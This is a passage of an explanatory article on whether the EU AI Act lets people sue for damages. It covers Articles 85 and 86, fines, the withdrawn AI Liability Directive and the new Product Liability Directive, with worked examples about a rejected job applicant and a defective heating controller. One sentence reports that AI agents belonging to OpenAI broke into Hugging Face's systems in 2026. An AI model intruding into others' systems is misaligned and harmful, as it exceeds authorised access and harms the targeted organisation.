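# Does the EU AI Act let individuals sue companies for damages?

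## The claim, and why the AI Act has no damages clause

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act has no clause that lets someone harmed by an AI system sue the company for damages, which is money a court orders a wrongdoer to pay the person harmed. People may assume it does because it carries large fines and covers decisions about jobs and loans.

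The AI Act contains no "private right of action" for damages, meaning that it does not itself entitle a harmed person to sue whoever breaks it for compensation. Anyone may complain to a regulator under Article 85, and some people may ask for an explanation of a decision under Article 86. A person who wants compensation has to rely instead on the rules on defective products, data protection law, or each country's own negligence rules.

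### Safety rules, enforced by regulators

Under Article 1, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the AI Act aims to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's method comes from product-safety law. Companies must meet requirements before and after a system reaches the market, and public authorities check that they do. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name, or on the deployer, which uses the system in its work, as an employer or a bank might.

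The Act imposes stricter duties on some uses of AI than on others. Article 5 bans some practices. "High-risk" systems must meet strict requirements. A system is high-risk either because of what it does, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I). Article 50 adds transparency duties, and separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which many other systems run.

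Much of the AI Act does not apply yet. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

National regulators called market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, it also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

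Nobody in this arrangement acts for the injured person, as the European Commission acknowledged while the AI Act was still a draft. In its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), recital 2 (recitals are the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's reasons), the Commission described the Act's requirements as authorisations, checks, monitoring and administrative sanctions meant to prevent damage. It wrote that such rules "do not provide individual relief" to people whom AI has already harmed.

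### Testing the claim on the text

A reader can verify this by checking only five articles. Article 85 provides the right to complain, and Article 86 the right to an explanation. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Articles 99 and 101 concern fines. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces all of these except Article 87, as they stand after the July 2026 amendments.

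The right to complain in Article 85 exists "without prejudice to other administrative or judicial remedies". This phrase only preserves remedies available under other laws. It could be misread as giving people a right to sue, but a person who has no claim under another law does not gain one from Article 85.

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 82 entitles anyone who has suffered material or non-material damage from a breach of the GDPR to compensation from the organisation responsible.

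| What a person may want | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| To complain to a regulator | Article 77 | Article 85 |
| To take the company to court for the breach | Article 79 | None |
| To receive compensation from the company | Article 82 | None |
| To see the company fined | Article 83 | Articles 99 and 101 |

The Act does use the word "liable" in a few passages of Articles 57 and 60, about companies that test AI systems under supervision or in real-world conditions. Those passages make the companies answerable for damage under "applicable Union and national liability law", meaning law outside the Act.

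Recital 9 also preserves, more generally, the rights and remedies that other EU law gives to consumers and other people whom AI may negatively affect. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include compensation under the 1985 product liability directive. This helps claimants because a company cannot argue that the AI Act has replaced the older routes to compensation, but it adds nothing to those routes.

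The newest ban in Article 5, added by the Digital Omnibus, covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, subject to detailed conditions. It applies from 2 December 2026. A company that breaks it faces the highest tier of fines but, as with the other bans, the person depicted has to seek damages under other law. Recital 16 of the amending regulation leaves open the national remedies that protect a person's image, privacy and dignity.

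### Where the fines go

The size of the fines is probably a big reason the Act looks like a source of compensation. A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches by providers and deployers, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving regulators wrong or misleading information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher.

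Article 99(7) requires whoever sets a fine to consider, where appropriate, how many people the breach affected and how much damage they suffered. Suppose a recruitment company with a turnover of €2 billion breaches its duties as the deployer of a high-risk hiring system, once those duties apply. The maximum fine would be 3% of its turnover, which is €60 million. Evidence that the system wrongly rejected 10,000 applicants could push the fine towards that maximum, but the applicants would receive none of it.

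The AI Office uses the same list of factors because Article 75c, which the Digital Omnibus added, incorporates Article 99(3) to (7). Under Article 75c(7), the AI Office's fines go to the general budget of the Union, as do the periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover that it can impose to make a company comply. Articles 99 and 101 do not specify where their fines go, and neither reserves any of the money for victims.

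The wording of Article 99(7) closely follows the GDPR's article on fines, under which fines also depend on the number of people affected and the damage they suffered. So the drafters of the AI Act had the GDPR as a model and adopted its method of setting fines, but not its right to compensation.

A fine might help victims indirectly. Under Article 99(7), regulators setting a fine also consider "any action taken by the operator to mitigate the harm" to the people affected. A company that pays its victims before the regulator decides could presumably ask for a lower fine on that ground. That would give it a reason to settle, though its victims would have no right to demand a settlement.

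Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament (MEP) who was one of the Act's lead negotiators, agrees. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that he said the Act provides no general civil liability regime, because fines may punish a breach without compensating anyone.

### The compensation law that was meant to go with it

The Commission deliberately left compensation out of the AI Act because it planned to deal with it in separate laws. On 28 September 2022, while the AI Act was still being negotiated, it proposed two directives. (A directive requires member states to pass national laws, whereas a regulation like the AI Act applies directly.) One, which became the Product Liability Directive of 2024, revised the rules that make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. The other,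 the AI Liability Directive, never became law.

The AI Liability Directive dealt with fault-based claims, in which the injured person has to prove that the defendant acted carelessly or intentionally and that this caused the damage. This can be very hard to prove when AI is involved. The injured person may not know how the system works or who made the relevant mistake, and the company holds the documents that would settle the matter. The European Commission proposed two changes to court procedure.

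The first would let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence it held about that system, even before the injured person had filed a claim for damages. The applicant would have to show that a claim was plausible and, if no claim had been filed, that the company had refused an earlier request. The court would limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove.

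The other change was a rebuttable presumption of causation, meaning that the court would take a causal link as proved unless the defendant disproved it. Its scope was narrower than the name suggests. Take a visitor to a warehouse who is hurt by a robot that the owner was running outside the area its instructions allowed. The visitor would still have to prove three things:

- that the owner broke a duty of care directly intended to prevent this kind of damage;
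- that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the robot did;
- that the robot's action caused the injury.

Only then would the court have presumed the remaining link, from the owner's breach to the robot's action. Failing to file paperwork with a regulator would not have been enough for the presumption. For systems outside the high-risk category, the court would also have had to find that proving the link was excessively difficult.

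The proposed directive would have made it easier to prove claims that already existed under national law or other EU law. The Commission wrote that it "does not create new liability claims". Summaries tend to omit this point. Digital Policy Alert, for instance, says that under the proposal victims "would be granted the right to claim damages". A reader who does not know that the proposal failed could easily conclude from that sentence that EU law on AI now contains such a right.

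### Withdrawal

The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file, reports that work on the proposal stopped until the AI Act was adopted and had only recently resumed when the Commission moved to withdraw it. The Commission's work programme of 11 February 2025 listed the proposal for withdrawal, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the reason given there: "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would consider another proposal or a different approach. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* records that the formal withdrawal followed the Commission's meeting of 16 July 2025 and that the notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

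Parliament could have asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the decision. Its Legal Affairs Committee recommended against this by 20 votes to 2, with 1 abstention, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025) for 3 December. The committee was less content with the decision than that vote suggests. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that the centre-right's opposition to a challenge was decisive, and that progressive members gave way to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

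The withdrawn AI Liability Directive is still confused with the Product Liability Directive. *The AI Liability Directive approaches* (2026), a Praesum.ai briefing for executives, is about the Product Liability Directive. The confusion matters to a claimant because the Product Liability Directive covers fewer kinds of loss than the withdrawn proposal would have.

### Was it a mistake to drop it?

Supporters of withdrawal mostly argued that the directive was unnecessary. Euronews (2025) reported that technology companies thought the revised product liability rules already dealt with the issue, while consumer organisations disagreed. A Liberal MEP quoted in Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* said there was "no known case" that existing law would not cover. Parliament's Internal Market Committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15 on 20 May 2025,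 according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Lagodinsky (2025), who disagrees with withdrawal, reports in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, was among those who argued that more liability rules could stifle innovation and investment.

Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP in charge of the directive, was the most prominent critic of its withdrawal. He told the IAPP that the AI Act tries to prevent harm, while the directive would have applied only once harm had occurred, so having the Act was no reason to drop the directive. He also blamed industry lobbying. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025) warned that companies would lose legal certainty too, since each of the 27 member states has its own liability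 law.

Existing law does not seem to cover every case. Cristina Frattone points out in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Product Liability Directive excludes purely financial loss and violations of personality rights such as privacy. Someone denied a loan because of a faulty credit-scoring system would therefore need a fault-based claim. That person may well have a claim in law, as those who called the proposed AI Liability Directive unnecessary say, but still be unable to prove it.

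It is less clear how much the directive would have helped. Recital 15 excluded cases in which a person made the decision and the AI system only gave advice, on the theory that causation is then no harder to prove than usual. Many hiring and lending decisions take that form, at least on paper. Frattone thought courts could have read the exclusion narrowly where the AI's advice had substantially shaped the decision. Mindy Duffourc, in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, sees a deeper weakness in the proposal, which left the meaning of "fault" to national law and so offered little help when nobody could tell who, if anyone, was at fault. Duffourc expects national courts to adapt. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* reports that a July 2025 study for the Parliament instead found both directives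 inadequate for high-risk AI and called for strict liability, which does not require proof that the defendant was careless.

The argument returned in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents belonging to OpenAI had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In a debate in Strasbourg on 22 October, Socialist and Green MEPs called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, answered that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. That answer does not address compensation, since the Act does not provide for payments to victims.

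Soares reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, defended the withdrawal by pointing to "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments vote on EU laws. Síkela also said the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. This is only loosely true of the AI Act. A national court may treat a breach of it as a sign of carelessness, but the claim for damages still rests on national law.

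Some MEPs who want new rules are asking for more than the Commission proposed in 2022. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI, so that companies would be liable for harm their models cause before going on sale.

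## Complaining to a regulator and asking for an explanation

The AI Act's rights to complain (Article 85) and to ask for an explanation (Article 86) do not lead directly to compensation, but either might provide information that helps with a claim under other law.

Suppose Anna applies for a job as a warehouse manager in December 2026. The employer ranks applicants with software licensed from another company. The software ranks her 212th out of 400, and the recruiter, who reads only the top 40 applications, rejects her. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

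### What Anna can complain about

Article 85, in the text that Eduverse reproduces, lets any person or organisation complain if it has "grounds to consider that there has been an infringement" of the Act. Anna does not have to show that the software harmed her. A trade union or a rival software company could make the same complaint.

The complaint does have to allege a breach of the AI Act, which is a serious obstacle at the moment. The duties that matter most for hiring software, such as human oversight and checks on training data for bias, do not apply until 2 December 2027, so Anna cannot complain in December 2026 that the employer or the software company ignored them.

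She could complain about a banned practice. For instance, if the employer had also used software to infer her emotions from a video interview, it would probably have broken Article 5, which bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 extend that ban to job candidates.

### National authority or AI Office

Complaints go to the national market surveillance authority unless the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for the system. Article 75(1), which the Digital Omnibus rewrote, gives the AI Office that responsibility when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the AI system and its underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, lists LinkedIn among these platforms.

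Even then, the AI Office supervises the system's provider, and a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. An employer that just uses someone else's software stays under the national authority. Anna might therefore need to complain to both the AI Office and the national authority about her rejection.

| Software that ranked Anna | Complaint about the software company | Complaint about the employer |
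|---|---|---|
| Made by a company with no general-purpose model of its own | National authority | National authority |
| Made by a company on its own general-purpose model | AI Office | National authority |
| Part of LinkedIn | AI Office | National authority |
| Made by the employer on its own general-purpose model | AI Office | AI Office |

National authorities remain responsible for some systems in the first situation, even though one company made both the system and the model. These exceptions cover AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. PPC Land points out that the list on the AI Office's complaint page omits the police, border authorities and financial institutions. Someone complaining about a bank's own credit-scoring system should rely on the list in the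 regulation.

Finding the national authority may be difficult. Member states had to designate at least one by 2 August 2025, but many were late. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a single point of contact by the summer of 2026. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent notifications that still depended on a final national decision. These notifications are only a rough guide to how many of the 27 countries have a working authority, because a country can appoint an authority before it notifies a contact point, and an appointed authority may not yet have the staff to handle complaints.

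### Using the AI Office's form

The AI Office takes complaints through an online form, the AI Act Complaint Tool. Complainants must name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents.

The form is only for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive responsibility. The Commission tells people not to use it for breaches of national law or other EU laws, so Anna can't use it to complain that the ranking was discriminatory or misused her data. The form also excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. Companies that build on another company's model have a separate channel for reporting those breaches.

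Anna would have to give her name and contact details, because this form does not accept anonymous complaints. The Commission says it treats complaints confidentially. A recruiter or engineer who knew about the problem from working with the provider or deployer might instead be able to use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which allows anonymity.

After submitting the form, Anna would receive a reference number to use in later messages. The AI Office would tell her if her complaint was outside its remit. With her consent, it could pass the complaint to the national market surveillance authority or to an authority that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body.

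That last referral could be useful because Article 77 of the AI Act lets bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights law obtain documents that companies keep under the Act, by asking the market surveillance authority for them. Anna has no such power. Once the duty to keep technical documentation applies, an equality body could obtain documentation about the ranking software that the employer would never show her.

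### What happens to the complaint

Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints "into account" in their market surveillance and to handle them under their own procedures. It sets no deadline and does not expressly entitle Anna to an investigation, a decision or even a reply. It also gives her no way to challenge an authority's inaction in court.

If the AI Office chooses to act on a complaint, Article 75a allows it to demand information, inspect premises or order a company to explain its system. It may also accept binding commitments from the company and close the case. The company has a right to see the AI Office's file, subject to confidentiality, but the Act gives the complainant no equivalent right.

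National authorities get better treatment than complainants. If an authority asks the AI Office to look into a company, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it will not. So it may help Anna to persuade her national authority to make the request, although the authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach.

If the AI Office finds a breach, it must publish the decision, naming the company and setting out the main content. Anna could cite that decision in a later claim for money. She may find it harder to get the evidence behind it, because the AI Office can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act.

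Under Article 77 of the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell the complainant about the progress and outcome of the complaint. Article 78 lets the complainant sue the authority if it does not handle the complaint or does not report on its progress or outcome for three months. Because the employer processed Anna's personal data, she can also complain to the data protection authority if she has grounds to think the processing broke the GDPR. For most people in her position, that will be the better complaint to make first.

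Recital 170 of the AI Act explains the lighter approach by stating that EU and national law already provide effective remedies to people adversely affected by AI systems. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), who work at the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, dispute this in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*. They argue that each existing remedy has practical weaknesses. For example, equality law requires the employer to disprove discrimination once a job applicant has established a preliminary case, but an applicant who cannot see how an algorithm works may struggle to establish one.

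The Act's approach has some merit. Product-safety regulators use complaints as information about where to look, and a duty to decide every one could take staff away from the most dangerous systems. That is a reason to let regulators set priorities, but it does not explain why Anna should have no right to a reply.

National law may give a complainant more rights than the AI Act does. A member state can add them when it sets up its authority, and general administrative law sometimes helps. In Germany, a person can sue an authority that has left an application undecided for three months without good reason, but only if they claim a right of their own to the decision. It is doubtful that Article 85 gives complainants such a right.

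### What Article 86 requires

Only a person affected by a decision has the right to an explanation, so it is narrower than the right to complain. Regardless of when the right starts to apply, Anna would have to meet several conditions to use it.

**The deployer must have made the decision.** The employer used the software and rejected Anna, so this condition is clearly met. It would be less clear if a recruitment agency had run the software and sent the employer a shortlist. Anna could then argue that leaving her off was itself a decision by the agency.

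The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to decisions based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. It excludes systems under point 2 of the annex, which covers critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. It also does not cover AI in Annex I products, so a patient could not use it to ask about a medical device unless the system was also listed in Annex III.

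**The decision must be taken "on the basis of" that output.** Recital 171 uses the stricter phrase "based mainly upon". An employer whose recruiter had read all 400 applications might cite the word "mainly" to argue that the ranking was only one factor. A recital cannot override the article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording. The argument would fail in Anna's case anyway, because her rank was the reason nobody read her application.

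Losing a job opportunity should qualify as a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR uses the same test, and its recital 71 gives automated recruitment as an example.

Anna herself must consider that the decision has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights. She would not have to prove discrimination before asking for an explanation, which is sensible because she may need the explanation to find out whether there was any.

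If she meets these conditions, the employer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. In a good answer, the employer would tell her that the software ranked all the applicants, that the recruiter read only the top 40, and that, for example, a two-year gap in her employment history had pushed her down the list. A statement that the employer "uses AI to support recruitment" would not be enough. But the wording does not clearly entitle her to the source code or to other candidates' scores.

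Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer and no consequence if the employer refuses. Anna could complain under Article 85. She could presumably also ask a national court to order an explanation, because EU regulations apply directly and this one gives her the right personally. The threat of a fine is weaker than for other breaches, because Article 99(4) does not list Article 86 and any penalty for an employer like Anna's would depend on national rules. Other EU or national law can create exceptions to the right.

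### The GDPR's right to an explanation

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. It overlaps mainly with Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from the customer's data. Providing a complex formula would not be sufficient, but it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would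 reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Anna could use this judgment now to support a request to know, for example, whether two more years of experience would have put her in the top 40. The GDPR also requires the employer to reply within one month, though it can extend this by two months if the request is complex.

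This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but employers often say that a human made the final choice. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* discusses, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the ranking was arguably an automated decision on Anna's application, even if a human made the final choice.

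If the recruiter had read every application and used the ranking as one of several considerations, the GDPR right would probably not apply. Article 86 still could, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated.

### When does Article 86 start to apply?

It is unclear whether Anna can use Article 86 in December 2026. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones specific parts of the Act but not Article 86, and the Digital Omnibus did not add Article 86 when it rewrote those exceptions in July 2026. On this reading, Anna has had the right to an explanation since August. That makes some sense, because an employer does not need new technical standards to explain why it rejected someone.

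The opposite reading relies on the words "high-risk AI system". Annex III only lists uses, and Article 6 makes the listed systems high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum confirms that the classification rules take effect for these systems on 2 December 2027. If no Annex III system is legally high-risk before that date, Article 86 cannot apply to any system until then.

The later date seems more likely to be right because of Article 111(2). Under that provision, apart from the bans in Article 5, the Act applies to operators of older high-risk systems, including deployers such as Anna's employer, only if the systems' designs change significantly after the high-risk rules take effect. Any hiring software in use in December 2026 predates December 2027. Anna therefore loses whether or not the software already counts as high-risk. If it does, Article 111(2) appears to exempt her employer, and if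 it does not, Article 86 does not cover the software.

No official guidance seems to settle the point. Recital 40 of the Digital Omnibus gives the reasons for postponing the high-risk obligations but does not mention the right to an explanation. For now Anna should base her request on the GDPR and cite Article 86 only as an additional ground.

Article 111(2) will still matter after December 2027. Suppose another employer rejects Anna in 2029, using software that went on sale in 2026 and has kept the same design. Read literally, Article 111(2) means this employer owes her no explanation under Article 86 either. Under Recital 39, the exemption applies to the type and model of the system, so it could cover an employer that first bought the software in 2028.

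An employer might lose the exemption before long, since software companies often update their products and a significant change in design would end it. For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must in any case comply by 2 August 2030. Anna could also argue that the exemption exists to spare companies from redesigning old products, and that giving an explanation requires no redesign. However, the exemption's wording refers to the whole regulation, which weakens her argument.

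### The cases from Bulgaria

The Sofia District Court has asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 in two cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) sets out 17 questions from the first, several of them on Article 86(1). According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), a telecoms company had sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that Article 86 covered the automatic calculation of the fees. The Bulgarian court asked whether customers can find out which algorithm produced a bill and whether a judge can demand the source code.

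The case may be a poor test of Article 86, because Annex III does not list ordinary phone billing. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) treated it as still undecided in May 2026. On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice found a second request in the same dispute manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had not supplied enough information. The official notice of that order, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), does not list the Bulgarian court's questions, so it does not show how the Court would read Article 86.

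The other case, C-245/25, could be more useful to Anna. In this dispute between two insurers, a court-appointed expert prepared a report with the help of software. EU Law Radar lists the case as pending. The Court of Justice has been asked whether the expert must account for every calculation the software made, and its answer could show how detailed an explanation under Article 86 has to be. It has also been asked whether the Act covers legal relationships that began before it applied but still have effects afterwards.

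Smith thought neither case could succeed on Article 86, "at least not yet", and saw problems in both besides timing. The Court of Justice may well resolve C-245/25 without deciding when the right to an explanation begins.

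## Claiming compensation for a defective AI product

A person injured by an AI product may be able to sue the manufacturer under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Liability is strict, so the person has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage the directive covers.

In an invented example, a manufacturer supplies a shop in January 2027 with a heating controller that uses AI to learn when people are at home. Marek buys it for €300. During normal use, it overheats, burns his hand, scorches a cabinet and corrupts the family photos on a hard drive next to it. Marek pays €3,000 for medical treatment, €400 to repair the cabinet and €250 to a specialist who recovers the photos. The controller no longer works.

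### Is it a product under the directive?

A heating controller is a physical object, so it would count as a product under either the new directive or the 1985 directive it replaces. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that lawyers used to dispute whether software on its own was a product. Article 4 of the new directive settles this by including software in the definition. Recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) confirms that this covers AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud.

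The directive also covers free products that a company supplies in the course of business. It excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an AI model online would normally owe nothing. But if the heating company built that model into its controller, it would be liable for the model's defects. Supplying software in return for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

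Recital 13 also states that information is not a product, which could make it harder for people harmed by chatbots to win compensation. In *Krone-Verlag* (C-65/20), decided under the 1985 directive, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it contained harmful health advice. A company whose chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of medicine might rely on that reasoning. The injured user could reply that the defect was in the software, which the new directive expressly covers. The user's argument looks stronger, but no court can have ruled on it yet.

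### When did it go on the market?

The new rules apply to products that companies first place on the EU market, or put into service, after 8 December 2026. Many older summaries give the date as "after 9 December" because the directive originally did. This was a mistake because the 1985 directive continues to apply only to products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product first supplied that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the correction, which appeared in the Official Journal on 7 May 2026.

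The applicable rules depend on when the manufacturer supplied the product, not on when the customer bought it or when the accident happened. If the manufacturer had supplied Marek's controller to the shop in November 2026, the old rules would apply.

Under recital 40, if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the modified version counts as a product made available at that time. A system first sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major upgrade in 2027. Routine updates would not have this effect. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a risk.

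### Which losses count?

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only people can claim, not companies. The directive does not cover the defective product itself, so Marek would have to seek a refund for the controller from the shop under consumer sales law.

| Marek's loss | Amount | New directive | 1985 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
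| Medical treatment | €3,000 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Cabinet | €400 | €400 | €0 |
| Recovery of photos | €250 | €250 | €0 |
| Controller | €300 | €0 | €0 |
| Total | €3,950 | €3,650 | €3,000 |

The €650 difference has two causes. First, the 1985 directive excludes the first €500 of property damage, which Januschewsky describes as a deductible, and repairing the cabinet cost less than that. If the repair had cost €900, Marek would have received €400 under the old rules. Second, the 1985 directive has no category for data. Marek could argue that his photos were property, which would bring his property damage to €650 and let him recover €150, but he could not count on a court agreeing.

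The new category for data is fairly narrow. It excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also used them privately, whereas the directive excludes property only if the owner used it exclusively for work. So if Marek ran a business from home, he could still claim for a cabinet that held both office files and family belongings, but not for a client list that he also used as his private address book. He would also have no loss to claim for if he could restore the photos from a backup at no cost.

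Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. An anxiety disorder that required therapy could qualify, but being upset about the accident alone would not. Marek could also claim for wages he lost while his hand healed. Whether he could get money for pain and suffering depends on national law. If a health insurer had paid for his treatment, it might take over that part of the claim.

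### Discrimination, privacy and lost money

The list in Article 6 is exhaustive. Recital 24 states that discrimination, privacy infringements and "pure economic loss" should not trigger liability by themselves. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data. Marek can recover his lost wages because they result from a burn. Anna, the rejected job applicant, cannot claim the salary she missed, even if she proves that the hiring software discriminated against her.

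Anna might have a claim if the rejection led to diagnosed depression, since that is a personal injury. But she would still have the difficult task of showing that the software was unsafe, rather than unfair or inaccurate, and that this caused her illness.

Claims for loss of privacy fail for a similar reason. If hackers copied data from Marek's controller that revealed when his house was empty, they would not have destroyed or corrupted it. He would have to claim under data protection law unless the leak led to other damage the directive covers, such as a burglar breaking his door.

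The directive does not cover financial loss, such as money an AI agent loses on a trade. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its AI agent's losses with the client. The directive forbids contract terms that limit a company's liability to an injured person, but only for liability under the directive, so it does not stop a bank from refusing to cover a bad trade.

### Whom to sue

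Marek would normally sue the manufacturer. For an AI system, this includes the company that the AI Act calls the provider. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer.

If the fault lay in an AI model that the heating company had bought from another firm and built into the controller, Marek could sue either company, or both, for the full amount. The companies would then have to settle between themselves who pays.

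When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the claimant can sue a fulfilment company, such as one that stores and dispatches the goods. A shop becomes liable if the claimant cannot identify any responsible company in the EU, asks the shop to name one (or to name its own supplier), and gets no answer within a month, so it is worth asking the shop early and in writing. An online marketplace is liable on the same terms if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was the seller.

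These rules work less well for an AI service that a foreign company supplies directly over the internet. There may be no importer, warehouse or shop, and if the company has no authorised representative in the EU, the claimant may have to sue it abroad or try to enforce a judgment there.

A deployer is not liable under the directive just for using a defective system. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is not its manufacturer, but it could become a manufacturer if it develops a tool for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a tool it bought and puts it into service.

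### What makes an AI product defective?

A product is defective under Article 7 if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Poor quality alone is not enough, so a controller is not defective just because it wastes gas, but it is if it burns people.

Courts judge whether a product is defective by the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, so warnings in the manual do not necessarily protect the manufacturer. They must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, how the product works with other devices, whether it meets cybersecurity requirements, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The heating company could not escape liability just because the controller had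 learned the dangerous setting on its own.

For many AI products, the difficult question will be how many mistakes people must accept. Suppose a diagnostic system misses one tumour in a hundred, while doctors miss three. A patient whose tumour it missed has suffered harm, but the system is not necessarily defective. Article 7 sets no acceptable error rate and does not specify whether courts should compare the system with a doctor or with other AI systems. Under the same article, a product is not defective solely because a better product or version exists. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects that courts will have to clarify when software errors give rise to a claim.

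### Getting evidence from the company

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, a claimant who has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Marek might ask for temperature logs, test results and records of similar accidents.

The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document, and it can order the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant. Unlike the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, Article 9 leaves requests for evidence made before a lawsuit to national law.

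Disclosure may be more useful in some countries than in others. Under Recital 42, evidence includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying the information it holds. Inside Privacy reports that Denmark's draft law expressly allows courts to order the creation of such documents, while Finland's limits orders to how the company presents existing evidence.

### When the court presumes a defect

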